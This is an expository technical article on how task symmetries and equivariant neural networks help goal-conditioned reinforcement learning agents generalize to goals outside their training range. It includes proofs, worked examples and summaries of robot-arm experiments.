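# Symmetry and equivariance as sources of goal generalization beyond the training range

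## Goal-conditioned agents and goals outside the training range

Goal generalization is the ability of a trained agent to reach goals that its training did not include. Collecting experience takes a lot of resources, so engineers usually train a robot arm or a simulated vehicle on goals from a limited region. They then want it to work elsewhere, but often it doesn't. An arm that reliably pushes a block to any spot on the right half of a table may fail on the left half, although the block and the table behave the same way there. Reflection across the middle of the table is a symmetry of this task, meaning a transformation that leaves the workings of the task unchanged. An engineer who knows about a symmetry can build it into the agent, so that the agent's behaviour on trained goals determines its behaviour on some goals outside its training. How far the agent generalizes depends on which symmetry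 is built in and whether the task really has it.

### States, actions and goals

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states s, actions a, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for the next state, a reward r(s, a), a distribution of starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π picks the actions. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high expected return.

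In the goal-conditioned version the reward depends on a goal g as well, which stays the same for a whole episode (one run from start to finish). A common choice is −1 for every step until the agent reaches g, and 0 once it is there. A goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) chooses an action from the current state and the supplied goal, so one network can serve many goals. The matching value function is

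Q(s, a, g) = E[ r_g(s₀, a₀) + γ r_g(s₁, a₁) + γ² r_g(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s and a₀ = a,

the expected return of an agent that takes action a in state s and follows π towards g from then on. With the −1 reward and γ near 1, it is roughly minus the number of steps still to go. Many algorithms train one network to estimate Q and a second to choose actions that the first rates highly. A wrong estimate of Q at an unfamiliar goal therefore turns into a wrong action.

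An agent that receives a reward of −1 everywhere except at the goal learns little if it never reaches the goal. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced the usual remedy, hindsight relabeling, in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. After an episode that misses its goal, the algorithm stores the episode again with the goal replaced by a state the agent did reach, so the failure becomes a success at a different goal. For example, a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net has learned how to hit a net further to the right. Relabeling is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not how the environment responds to them. In a puzzle where the agent must flip n bits one at a time to match a target pattern, a standard Q-learning network could handle at most 13 bits without relabeling and up to 50 with it. But relabeling only adds goals that the agent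 happened to reach, so regions it never enters stay outside the training range.

### What makes a goal new

Suppose the training goals for the block-pushing arm fill the right half of the table. A new spot on that half, a few millimetres from the spots used in training, lies within the training range, and a network with enough data will usually interpolate to it. A spot on the left half is an out-of-range goal because it has zero probability under the training distribution. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) calls such cases "out-of-support" and distinguishes them from a milder shift, in which the test goals come from the same region as the training goals but in different proportions. Rigorous guarantees exist for the milder shift, provided that no goal's frequency rises by more than a fixed factor.

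An out-of-combination case has parts that each occurred in training, but never together. Suppose two people recorded the demonstrations for the arm, one always pushing the block from the front edge to the near corner and the other from the back edge to the far corner. A test that starts at the front edge with the far corner as its goal combines a familiar start and a familiar goal that were never paired in training. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) formalizes this for imitation learning with data from several policies. In training, each state is paired with goals that the policy collecting the data went on to reach, while in the test it is paired with goals that the mixture of all those policies can reach. Value functions have the same problem. Hong, Yang and Agrawal (2022) point out in *Bilinear Value Networks* that a network trained on (s_A,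 a_A, g_A) and (s_A, a_B, g_B) may be wrong about (s_A, a_A, g_B) if it processes all three inputs together.

Whether a goal counts as outside the training range or as a new combination of familiar parts depends partly on how one represents the input. Bilinear transduction, the method of Netanyahu and colleagues, uses this to rewrite some out-of-range goals as new combinations. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026) extends the method to robots that learn from visual demonstrations.

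### Plain networks far from their data

Training adjusts a network until its outputs match the targets on the training data. Many functions match those targets equally well but differ on other inputs. Which one the network learns depends on the architecture and the training procedure, neither of which has any built-in connection to the task.

Extrapolation is fairly well understood for one common type of network, the plain feedforward network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that along a ray tv from the origin, with v a fixed direction and t growing, the slope of the network's output approaches a constant, and the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof covers only two-layer networks in an idealized limit (infinite width, infinitesimal training steps), but in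 experiments across depths, widths and learning rates, straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training range always had an R² above 0.99. So a network of this kind can be right far outside the training range only if the target function is itself nearly straight along such rays. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root targets.

A neural network can fail to extrapolate even a linear target function. Xu and colleagues proved that a two-layer network, given enough data, recovers such a function everywhere if the training region contains points in every direction from the origin. When they restricted some coordinates to positive values or held one coordinate fixed, the errors outside the training data became much larger.

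*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that, instead of continuing in a straight line, predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs leave the training distribution. This constant tends to be close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. Architecture may explain part of the difference from the earlier results on linear extrapolation. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied layer normalization, which rescales the activations in a layer to a standard mean and spread. They proved that for infinitely wide ReLU networks without it, some finite training set makes the expected output grow without limit. With one such layer anywhere in the network, the expected output stays bounded for any training set. In their toy problems, the plain networks continued the trend at the edge of the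 data, while the normalized ones flattened out. Flattening out is clearly preferable if the output is a voltage for a motor, but it is no more likely to be correct. The number of steps to a goal grows with distance, so an estimate that levels off at the edge of the data will be too low for far goals.

In *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) used a general theory of distribution shift, without knowledge of the particular task, to bound how far an imitating policy can fall short of an expert on new pairs of state and goal. One term in the bound measures the distance between the training and test distributions. If the two do not overlap at all, this term takes its maximum value of 2, and the bound exceeds the largest shortfall that the rewards permit, so it provides no information. The bound is useful where the distributions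 overlap, and their advice to weight rare training pairs more heavily makes sense there, but a useful guarantee for goals entirely outside the training range requires some further assumption.

Plain networks sometimes generalize beyond the training range too. Yang and colleagues trained agents to move a point in the plane, with data mainly from the upper half of a circle of radius 10, and tested them on full circles of radius 10 and 20. Simple imitation generalized well to the unseen goals when the data came from a clean expert, but with noisy data from a weaker policy it fitted the noise and failed. Agents trained on the clean expert data with a more cautious algorithm, which assigns low values to actions missing from the data, stayed in the upper half.

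Netanyahu and colleagues found a similar unevenness in experiments on a simulated arm. They trained on goals to one side of a line and tested on goals to the other. When the arm only had to reach a point, a plain network ended on average 0.036 from the goal (the expert ended 0.006 away), and a linear model did nearly as well as the expert. When the arm had to push an object, the plain network's average error was 0.258, in a task whose training region was only 0.3 wide, and the linear model did just as badly. Reaching seems to be close to a linear problem, but pushing isn't.

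### How researchers split the goals

Most experiments on out-of-range goals use one of a few splits. In a near-to-far split, the training goals lie within some distance of a centre and the test goals lie beyond it. In a left-to-right split, a line divides the workspace into a training half and a test half. Hong and colleagues used both on a simulated robot arm and switched off hindsight relabeling during training. With relabeling on, if the arm accidentally knocked a block across the line, the block's resting place would become a training goal, and the test region would leak into training. Their scores come from further training on the new goals, so they measure how fast an agent adapts more than how well it performs before that training.

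Yang and colleagues tested trained agents, without further training, on 9 tasks with goals inside the training range and 17 with goals outside it. The average success rate of simple imitation fell from 59.5% in range to 21.7% out of range. The best of the nine methods they compared fell from 91.2% to 70.9%. Results varied a lot between tasks. When the arm had to slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, that best method fell from 77.4% on near goals to 25.1% on far ones.

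Training on goals in one quadrant and testing on goals in all four suits questions about rotation. In *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, Tangri, Huang and colleagues (2025) drew both coordinates of each training goal, measured from the centre of the workspace, from [0, r], and both coordinates of each test goal from [−r, r]. Their method with built-in rotation symmetry did better than the version without it, but both did worse than when trained on the whole workspace. About a quarter of the test goals still fall in the training quadrant, which somewhat inflates every method's score.

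"Far" can also refer to the length of the trip. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies whether a policy that succeeds on short trips throughout a space will also succeed on long ones. In this setting, each goal may itself be familiar.

### Groups, invariance and equivariance

Draw an arrow from the origin to the point (2, 1) and rotate it a quarter turn anticlockwise. Its tip is now at (−1, 2). In general, a rotation through the angle θ sends (x, y) to

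(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ).

The rotations of the plane form a group, meaning that one rotation followed by another is again a rotation, and every rotation has a reverse that undoes it. Doing nothing counts as a rotation through zero degrees. The four rotations through 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a smaller group. Here h denotes an element of the group, and hv denotes the arrow that h turns v into.

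The arrow (2, 1) has length √5 both before and after the quarter turn. Length is invariant under rotation: f(hv) = f(v). Doubling the arrow and then turning it gives (−2, 4), and so does turning it and then doubling it. Doubling is equivariant, meaning that the output turns with the input: f(hv) = h f(v). Many functions are neither invariant nor equivariant. For example, the arrow's horizontal coordinate goes from 2 to −1, and the −1 can't be worked out from the 2 and the quarter turn alone, because it comes from the vertical coordinate.

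### A point on an open plane

A very small task is enough to compare the various remedies. A point agent moves on an open plane with no walls or obstacles. Its state s is its position, an action a is a displacement of length at most 0.1, and the next state is s + a. Each step costs −1 until the agent stands on the goal. One optimal policy walks straight at the goal in full steps and shortens the last one:

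π*(s, g) = g − s if the distance |g − s| is at most 0.1, and 0.1 (g − s) / |g − s| otherwise.

Training draws the start and the goal independently and uniformly from the unit square, where both coordinates lie between 0 and 1. Straight routes between two points of the square stay inside it, so a network that learns to imitate π* on these routes is trained on no positions outside the square.

The network must learn the formula from examples that each map four numbers to two. All four inputs are non-negative in training, and Xu and colleagues found large errors with this kind of one-sided data. Subtracting 0.5 from every coordinate would spread the data in all directions, which would meet their condition if the target were simply g − s. But the cap on the step length makes the target nonlinear, so their guarantee no longer applies. The choice of origin affects the network even though nothing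 on the plane marks one. A network that drifts to a constant far from its data would do even worse. Swapping start and goal reverses the optimal step, so the steps in training average to zero. The best constant guess under squared error is therefore zero, and the agent would not move.

Three test cases put the agent outside its training range:

- (a) Start (−0.2, 0.5), goal (−0.8, 0.1). Both points lie outside the square, about 0.72 apart.
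- (b) Start (0.4, 0.4), goal (−0.4, −0.4). The start is well inside the square and the goal is outside it, at a distance of about 1.13.
- (c) Start (0, 0), goal (3, 0). The start is a corner of the square. The goal is 3 away, and no two points of the square are further apart than √2, or about 1.41.

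## How a task symmetry fixes behaviour at unseen goals

On the open plane, the best way to walk a given distance in a given direction is the same wherever the walk starts. An agent with this symmetry built in can therefore reuse what it learned inside the unit square for some pairs of start and goal outside it, and a short proof shows which ones.

### Moving state, action and goal together

Rotating the start of a trip while the goal stays put gives a different trip, so a symmetry of a goal-reaching task has to move the goal as well. Tangri and colleagues define a goal-conditioned group-invariant MDP by two conditions. For every transformation h in the group, and for all states, actions and goals,

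p(hs′ | hs, ha) = p(s′ | s, a)

r(hs, ha, hg) = r(s, a, g),

where r(s, a, g) is the reward r_g(s, a) for an agent pursuing g. Under the first condition, the transformed action takes the transformed state to the transformed next state with the same probability as before. Under the second, the transformed trip earns the same reward.

The notation is valid only if hs is a possible state, ha a permitted action and hg a possible goal. For the point agent, the permitted actions are all displacements of length at most 0.1. They form a disc, which every rotation maps onto itself. If the limit of 0.1 applied to each coordinate separately, the actions would form a square, which only quarter turns map onto itself. A rotation by 30 degrees, for example, would turn some permitted actions into forbidden ones.

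With the disc of actions, the point agent's task meets both conditions for rotations about the origin. Rotating s and a and then adding them gives the same point as adding them and then rotating the sum, and the agent is at g exactly when the rotated agent is at the rotated goal. The task also meets both conditions for translations, but here h acts differently on states and actions. A translation by a vector c replaces s with s + c and g with g + c but leaves a unchanged, because an action is a displacement and has no position. Similarly, in Tangri and colleagues' robot-arm tasks, rotating the scene rotates the horizontal part of the gripper's movement but does not affect its vertical movement or the opening of its fingers.

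Wang, Walters and Platt (2022) argue in *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* that the first condition holds for a robot arm handling objects because Newtonian physics does not depend on the choice of reference frame. (SO(2) is the group of all rotations of the plane.) Whether the second condition holds depends on the reward, which the engineer chooses.

### Origins in model minimization

The idea predates deep reinforcement learning. Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, wanted to shrink an MDP before solving it. Existing methods merged two states only if each action had an equivalent effect in both. Ravindran and Barto give the example of a grid symmetric about its south-west to north-east diagonal, where cells A and B are mirror images. Going east from A and going north from B both bring the agent one step closer to the goal,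 and they lead to cells that are also mirror images. Existing methods could not merge A and B, because going east from A is not equivalent to going east from B.

Ravindran and Barto solved this by letting the names of the actions change from state to state. Their MDP homomorphism maps a large MDP onto a smaller one, with one map σ for the states and a separate map α_s for the actions available in each state s. It has to preserve rewards, and it has to preserve transition probabilities after merging:

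r̄(σ(s), α_s(a)) = r(s, a)

p̄(σ(s′) | σ(s), α_s(a)) = the sum of p(s″ | s, a) over all s″ with σ(s″) = σ(s′),

where the bars mark the smaller MDP. For finite MDPs they proved that a state-action pair has the same optimal value as its image. They also proved that an optimal policy of the small MDP yields an optimal policy of the large one. If several actions in s have the same image, the large policy divides the image's probability equally among them.

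Ravindran and Barto credit Zinkevich and Balch's *Symmetry in Markov Decision Processes and Its Implications* (2001) with an earlier definition of MDP symmetries and with algorithms that exploit them. Van der Pol and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020). The outputs of their policy networks rotate or reflect along with the inputs, so the agent never has to construct the smaller MDP. According to Wang and colleagues, these experiments covered only a small set of simple tasks. Wang and colleagues defined the group-invariant MDP, which they noted is a special case of a homomorphism, and applied it to robot manipulation. Their definition did not include goals, which Tangri and colleagues later added.

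### Why the optimal values are invariant

Adding the goal requires almost no new mathematics. Tangri and colleagues treat the pair (s, g) as one enlarged state x, so hx means (hs, hg). During an episode, g stays fixed and s evolves according to p. If the task meets the two conditions, the enlarged MDP is group-invariant in the ordinary sense: P(hx′ | hx, ha) = P(x′ | x, a) and R(hx, ha) = R(x, a).

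The optimal value function Q* satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, which equates the value of an action with its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally afterwards:

Q*(x, a) = R(x, a) + γ Σ_x′ P(x′ | x, a) max_a′ Q*(x′, a′).

The proof compares this equation at (x, a) with the same equation at (hx, ha).

1. At the transformed pair, the equation reads Q*(hx, ha) = R(hx, ha) + γ Σ_x′ P(x′ | hx, ha) max_a′ Q*(x′, a′).

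2. Because h is reversible, hx′ runs through every enlarged state exactly once as x′ does, and likewise for ha′ and the actions. Writing hx′ for x′ and ha′ for a′ only changes the order of the terms, so the right-hand side equals R(hx, ha) + γ Σ_x′ P(hx′ | hx, ha) max_a′ Q*(hx′, ha′).

3. The two conditions remove h from the reward and the transition probability, which leaves Q*(hx, ha) = R(x, a) + γ Σ_x′ P(x′ | x, a) max_a′ Q*(hx′, ha′).

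4. Now define a new function F(x, a) = Q*(hx, ha). Step 3 becomes F(x, a) = R(x, a) + γ Σ_x′ P(x′ | x, a) max_a′ F(x′, a′), which is the Bellman equation that Q* satisfies.

5. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, this equation has only one bounded solution. If two solutions differed by at most D anywhere, the equation would imply that they differ by at most γD, and repeating the argument shrinks the difference to zero. So F = Q*.

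In the original notation, Q*(hs, ha, hg) = Q*(s, a, g), so the optimal value function is invariant. In continuous spaces, an integral replaces the sum. Wang and colleagues' proof makes a small error here by putting the maximum over next actions outside the integral, which would make the agent choose its next action before seeing which state it has reached. With the maximum inside, where Ravindran and Barto put it, the same steps work.

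### Several equally good actions

An action is optimal at x if no other action has a higher Q*. Since Q*(hx, ha) = Q*(x, a), the action a is optimal at x exactly when ha is optimal at hx. If each x has only one optimal action, the optimal policy is therefore equivariant, meaning that π*(hs, hg) = h π*(s, g). Wang and colleagues and Tangri and colleagues state the result in this form.

Several actions are often equally good, though. When the point agent is 0.15 from its goal, it needs two steps, and any first step that ends within 0.1 of the goal is optimal. An agent could veer left in one part of the plane and right in another without losing reward, so its policy would be optimal but not equivariant. In general, the set of optimal actions is equivariant, and one can choose an optimal policy that is also equivariant, such as walking straight at the goal in this task.

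An optimal equivariant policy sometimes has to choose at random. Suppose a round rock lies exactly halfway between the start and the goal, and the symmetry is reflection across the line through both points. This reflection leaves the start, the goal and the rock in place, so a deterministic equivariant policy must pick an action that the reflection also leaves unchanged. It can only move along the line or stand still, but the quickest routes pass the rock on the left or the right. A policy that chooses left or right with equal probability is both optimal and equivariant. When there are finitely many actions, choosing uniformly at random among all the optimal ones always gives an equivariant optimal policy.

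### One pair settles its orbit

The orbit of a pair (s, g) is the set of pairs (hs, hg) for all h in the group. If an equivariant policy takes action a at (s, g), it takes ha at (hs, hg) for every h, even if training never included that pair.

This carries over from single actions to whole trajectories. Cioba, Kayal and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Using known Invariances*, note that under an equivariant policy a trajectory and its transformed copy have the same return and the same probability. An agent that reaches g from s in 93% of attempts will therefore also reach hg in 93% of attempts, provided it starts from the corresponding state hs. If training left the agent with a tendency to make some mistake at (s, g), it has the same tendency to make the transformed mistake at every state-goal pair in the orbit.

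Equivariance does not constrain how a policy's actions on one orbit relate to its actions on another. Replacing an equivariant policy's actions on a single orbit with different ones, transformed consistently, leaves the policy equivariant. A trained network usually gives similar outputs on neighbouring orbits, but this is ordinary interpolation, which plain networks also do. A symmetry therefore determines behaviour at an unseen pair of start and goal only if the same transformation carries both into the training range.

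Whether a symmetry fixes behaviour at an unseen goal also depends on the starting position. Suppose the block-pushing arm from the introduction has a reflection built in and trained on goals in the right half of the table. The reflection determines how to push a block between two points on the left if training included the mirror-image push on the right. Pushing a block from right to left mirrors a push from left to right, so the reflection determines it only if some training pushes began on the left. If all of them began on the right, the arm has no reliable way of pushing a block across the middle.

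### The three cases solved

In case (a) the agent starts at (−0.2, 0.5) and its goal is at (−0.8, 0.1). A clockwise quarter turn about the origin sends (x, y) to (y, −x), which takes the start to (0.5, 0.2) and the goal to (0.1, 0.8). Both lie in the unit square, so training covered this pair. The optimal first step there is about (−0.055, 0.083). Turning that step back anticlockwise gives (−0.083, −0.055), which points from the original start straight to its goal. An agent with the four quarter turns built in gets case (a) right if it has learned the matching trip in the square.

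Neither quarter turns nor finer rotations about the origin help with case (b), where the start is (0.4, 0.4) and the goal is (−0.4, −0.4). The two points lie in opposite directions from the origin, and any rotation keeps them opposite. The unit square lies within one quadrant, so no rotation can bring both points into it.

Translations do help, because adding 0.5 to every coordinate moves the start to (0.9, 0.9) and the goal to (0.1, 0.1), both inside the square. The displacement from start to goal stays (−0.8, −0.8), and the optimal action does not change. Translations also settle case (a), where the displacement is (−0.6, −0.4). Adding (0.9, 0.1) moves that trip inside the square, from (0.7, 0.6) to (0.1, 0.2).

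Two start-goal pairs belong to the same translation orbit exactly when they have the same displacement. Training in the unit square therefore covers every displacement whose coordinates both lie between −1 and 1, but unevenly. For independent uniform starts and goals, the density of a displacement (u, v) is (1 − |u|)(1 − |v|), which is 0.24 for case (a) and 0.04 for case (b), compared with 1 for the shortest trips. The symmetry links case (b) to training examples, but those examples are fairly rare, so the agent may have learned them poorly.

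Adding quarter turns to the translations covers no further pairs, because a quarter turn maps the range of covered displacements onto itself. Adding all rotations covers more pairs. For example, a goal 1.2 to the right of the start has the displacement (1.2, 0), which never occurs in the square, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives about (0.85, 0.85), which does occur. With all rotations and translations, two pairs share an orbit exactly when the distance from start to goal is the same.

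Rotations and translations cannot map case (c), the trip from (0, 0) to (3, 0), into the unit square, because they preserve distance and no two points in the square are 3 apart. Enlarging the plane would change distances, but it is not a symmetry of this task, because it would turn a permitted step of 0.1 into a longer, forbidden one. Reaching far goals requires an assumption beyond these symmetries, such as one about how to split long trips into short ones.

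### Faster learning is a separate claim

The orbit argument concerns which pairs a trained agent can handle. Much of the literature on symmetry in reinforcement learning instead claims that an agent with a built-in symmetry needs less experience to master its training task. Either benefit can occur without the other. An agent that trains on the whole workspace may learn faster with a symmetry even though no goal is new to it, and a symmetry that fixes behaviour at an unseen goal does so however long the training took.

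In a finite MDP, a standard Q-learning agent keeps a table with one entry for each state-action pair and updates one entry per step. Cioba and colleagues update all the entries in the current pair's orbit at once. They bound the regret, which is the total reward lost during learning compared with an optimal agent. The standard bound grows with the square root of the number of state-action pairs, and theirs replaces that number with the number of orbits. An orbit has at most |G| members, where |G| is the number of transformations in the group, so the bound falls by a factor of at most √|G|. For the eight symmetries of a square (four rotations and four reflections), √|G| is about 2.8.

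The main result is for kernel methods, which predict the value of an unfamiliar input from its similarity to inputs already seen. Averaging the similarity measure, or kernel, over the group makes every prediction invariant and lowers the upper bound on regret by a factor of |G|, the size of the group. The result assumes that the group is finite and known in advance, that the rewards and transition probabilities belong to the class of smooth functions the averaged kernel can represent, and that the kernel's eigenvalues shrink at a certain rate. Actual regret may not fall by as much, because the result only concerns an upper bound.

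Cioba and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake, a small grid on which an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. The state lists the positions of the agent, the goal and four holes, much like the enlarged state in the proof. With random layouts, the agent earned higher returns on 40 test layouts using the invariant kernel than using a standard one, although returns were still rising when training ended after 2,000 episodes. In some experiments with short training runs, the gap between the two kernels differed from the theoretical prediction. The simplest form of the algorithm is also slow, with a running time that grows with the fourth power of the number of episodes.

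Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, count something else: the episodes in which the agent's policy falls more than ε short of the optimum. They assume episodes of fixed length L, finitely many states and actions, a known reward and an exact symmetry. They take an existing bound for general MDPs and apply it to the smaller MDP that remains after merging each orbit. On a ring of cells whose |G| rotations leave the actions unchanged, the count is at most, with probability 1 − δ and up to logarithmic factors,

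L² C |S × A| / (|G| ε²) · ln(1/δ),

where |S × A| is the number of state-action pairs before merging and C is the largest number of possible next states. Without the symmetry, |G| is absent from the denominator. Their lower bound for the ring falls by the same factor.

The general theorem in that preprint is stronger than this result, and it looks wrong. It divides by the orbit size of the states and again by the orbit size of the actions. For example, four distinct rotated copies of a grid state and four compass moves make 16 state-action pairs. A quarter turn rotates the state and action together, so the 16 pairs form four orbits of four. Dividing by four twice would leave a single pair, which would treat walking towards the goal and walking away from it as equivalent. The ring avoids this problem because its rotations don't change the actions.

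For continuous spaces, Mazouz and colleagues replace the number of states and actions with the number of small balls needed to cover them after merging. This version requires the spaces to be bounded and the rewards and transitions to change gradually. The transformations must preserve distances, and each one except the identity must move every state and action. The last requirement excludes rotations about a point inside the workspace, because they leave that point in place. The proof also counts merged states and merged actions separately, so it has the same problem as the general theorem.

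Mazouz and colleagues also ran experiments on the ring. An agent moves one or two cells at a time in search of a single rewarding cell, and most of the others carry a small penalty. The symmetry-aware version rotates each ring so that the goal is always at cell zero, then trains the same kind of network as the baseline. With 5 cells, symmetry made little difference (about 290 steps to converge, against 281 without it). With 20 cells the symmetry-aware agent needed 617 steps and the baseline 1,444, and with 40 cells they needed 2,157 and 177,334. The advantage therefore grew with the size of the group, but the speedups of about 2 and 82 do not match the factor |G| in the bound, which is 20 and 40 for these rings. The goal could be in any cell during training, so these figures measure speed of learning and not generalization to unseen goals.

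## Rotation-equivariant policies and critics

An agent whose policy network, or actor, is equivariant applies the quarter turn of case (a) automatically, whatever the network's weights are. The critic, the network that estimates Q, has to be invariant instead. Engineers build both from equivariant layers, because a chain of equivariant layers is also equivariant.

### Which inputs rotate

The engineer first has to specify how each input and output changes when the scene rotates about a vertical axis. As before, horizontal movements rotate, while heights and finger openings stay fixed. In the robot-arm tasks of Wang and colleagues, the agent commands a change in the gripper's angle. This number also stays fixed, because turning 10 degrees anticlockwise means the same thing in a rotated scene, whereas an absolute compass heading would change with the scene. If the input is an image from above,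 rotation moves the pixels but leaves the colour or depth in each one unchanged.

For a random policy to be equivariant, its randomness must rotate along with its average action. Wang and colleagues' actor outputs an average and a standard deviation for each component of the action, and they treated the standard deviations as unchanged by rotation. But a quarter turn should swap the standard deviations of the two horizontal components, so the random policy is exactly equivariant only if those two are equal. This problem does not affect the average action, which their agents used in tests.

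### A layer for four rotations

Suppose the input is the arrow v = (2, 1), which points from the centre of the workspace to the goal, and the layer has four outputs. An ordinary layer would have eight free weights. A layer with the four quarter turns built in has just two, for example w = (1, 2), and gets the other six by turning w through 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which gives (−2, 1), (−1, −2) and (2, −1). Each output is the inner product of v with one of these arrows (multiply matching coordinates and add):

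(1, 2) · (2, 1) = 4

(−2, 1) · (2, 1) = −3

(−1, −2) · (2, 1) = −4

(2, −1) · (2, 1) = 3.

A quarter turn anticlockwise changes the input to (−1, 2), and the outputs become 3, 4, −3 and −4. These are the same four numbers as before, shifted one place to the right, with the last moved to the front. Two quarter turns shift them two places, and so on. Mathematicians call this behaviour the regular representation of the group.

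The next step has to preserve the shift. A ReLU does, because it applies the same rule to every entry. It turns (4, −3, −4, 3) into (4, 0, 0, 3), and the shifted version, (3, 4, −3, −4), into (3, 4, 0, 0). An input that rotation doesn't change, such as a height, must add the same amount to all four entries.

A second layer with four inputs and four outputs would normally have 16 weights. Here it has only four, because the weight between two places depends only on how far apart they are around the circle, counted in one direction. One such layer takes each entry, adds twice the next entry and subtracts the previous one. It maps (4, 0, 0, 3) to (1, −4, 6, 11). Shifting the input by one place gives (3, 4, 0, 0), which the layer maps to (11, 1, −4, 6), so the output is again shifted by one place.

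The last layer turns four numbers into a movement. In the simplest design, the four entries push right, up, left and down, so the horizontal movement is the first entry minus the third, and the vertical movement is the second minus the fourth. This gives (−5, −15) for the original goal and (15, −5) for the rotated goal, which is a quarter turn of the first movement. Both movements lead away from their goals because the weights were arbitrary. Equivariance makes the network equally right or wrong in all four directions, but training still has to find weights that produce movements toward the goal.

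Real networks stack many of these vectors. Tangri and colleagues used eight rotations, with 256 vectors of eight numbers in each hidden layer. When the input is an image, the layer slides a small filter and its rotated copies across it.

Training can't undo the pattern, because the optimizer adjusts only w and the turned copies change with it. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, Hongbo Wang (2026) compared shared weights with a full weight matrix that only started out with an equivariant pattern. After training on noisy data, the full matrix had drifted from the pattern under both optimizers tested, while the shared weights still matched it exactly.

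### An invariant critic

Tangri and colleagues' critic has two encoders. One maps the state and action to a vector φ(s, a), the other maps the goal to a vector ψ(g), and the inner product of the two vectors is Q(s, a, g). Training raises the inner product when g is a state the agent later reached after taking a in s, and lowers it when g is a random state from another trajectory. This method, contrastive reinforcement learning, needs no hand-written reward. The inner product comes to reflect how likely the agent is to reach the goal, with later arrivals discounted.

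Both encoders are equivariant, so rotating the whole scene shifts both vectors by the same number of places. Suppose φ(s, a) = (4, 0, 0, 3) and ψ(g) = (1, 2, 0, 1). Their inner product is 4 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 7. If the whole scene rotates a quarter turn, the vectors become (3, 4, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 2, 0). Their inner product is 3 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 7, because the same pairs of numbers are still multiplied together. But if only the goal rotates, the inner product of (4, 0, 0, 3) and (1, 1, 2, 0) is 4. The critic's output therefore stays the same when the whole scene rotates but still depends on the direction of the goal relative to the state and action. The distance between the two vectors has the same property and did slightly better on average in Tangri and colleagues' tests.

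A simpler way to get an invariant critic is to make each encoder invariant by pooling over the rotations first, for instance by keeping only the largest of the four numbers. In the example this leaves 4 and 2, whose product is 8. The product is still 8 if only the goal rotates, so the critic's output no longer depends on the goal's direction. If the point agent is at the origin and the goal is at (1, 0), stepping right and stepping left are half-turns of each other, so a pooled encoder gives both the same output. The pooled critic therefore gives the same score to a step towards the goal and a step away from it.

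Tangri and colleagues compared the two designs using an ordinary actor in both, so only the critic differed. The critic without pooling did much better on average over four runs per task.

Pooling is fine once the network has combined all the inputs. Wang and colleagues' critic encodes the state, joins it to the action, passes both through further equivariant layers, and only then takes the largest entry over the rotations. They avoided a linear final layer for a related reason. The only linear way to turn one of these shifting vectors into an invariant number is to add up its entries and multiply by a constant. A linear layer that receives one vector for the state and another for the action therefore computes a weighted total of the two sums, which stays the same even if only one of the vectors shifts. The inner product can change in that case because it multiplies the entries of one vector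 by those of the other.

Wang and colleagues also tried making only the actor or only the critic equivariant. The equivariant actor helped more in five of six tasks, and making both equivariant was always best.

### Training at a single orientation

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether built-in rotational symmetry carries over to unseen orientations. A simulated arm learned tasks such as pulling open a drawer. Its input was a depth image centred on the gripper, and it learned from its own experience and expert demonstrations. The drawer always faced the same way during training but was turned in a random direction for testing. Wang and colleagues usually add four randomly rotated copies of every recorded step to the training data, but they left these out so that no agent could learn about other orientations from the data.

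Across four runs, the equivariant agents, which had eight rotations built in, handled the random drawer orientations, and none of the conventional agents did. The conventional agents' failure is unsurprising because they had trained on only one orientation. When Wang and colleagues also kept the drawer's orientation fixed in testing, the equivariant agents had a smaller advantage, which suggests that the symmetry mostly helped with orientation rather than improving the network in general.

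The equivariant agents' success goes slightly beyond what the symmetry guarantees. A random orientation can be up to 22.5 degrees from the nearest multiple of 45, and the network has to interpolate across that gap. The permitted horizontal movements also formed a square, because each component could range from −5 to 5 centimetres, and a square is symmetric under only the quarter turns among the eight rotations.

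The agent received no separate goal in these tasks. The image showed the drawer's position and orientation, and the agent's aim was always to open the drawer.

### Training on goals in one quadrant

Tangri and colleagues' one-quadrant test, described earlier, did use supplied goals. The simulated tasks were pushing a block to a target and picking a block up to place it at a target. The agents with eight built-in rotations outperformed the plain contrastive agents and varied less from run to run, over three runs according to the figure caption and four according to the text. However, they still did worse than when they were trained on the whole workspace.

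Exact symmetry would not predict this drop. The eight rotations include the quarter turns, which map the training quadrant onto each of the others. If the starting positions are spread symmetrically around the centre and the physics is the same in every direction, every test trip is a rotated copy of a training trip, so the trained agent should succeed equally often in all four quadrants. Training on the whole workspace would add only rotated copies of the same trips.

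Tangri and colleagues report the drop but don't test for a cause. One possible explanation is that the physics isn't quite symmetric. The arm reaches in from one side of the table, and if its gripper keeps a fixed orientation, pushing a block sideways differs from pushing it forwards.

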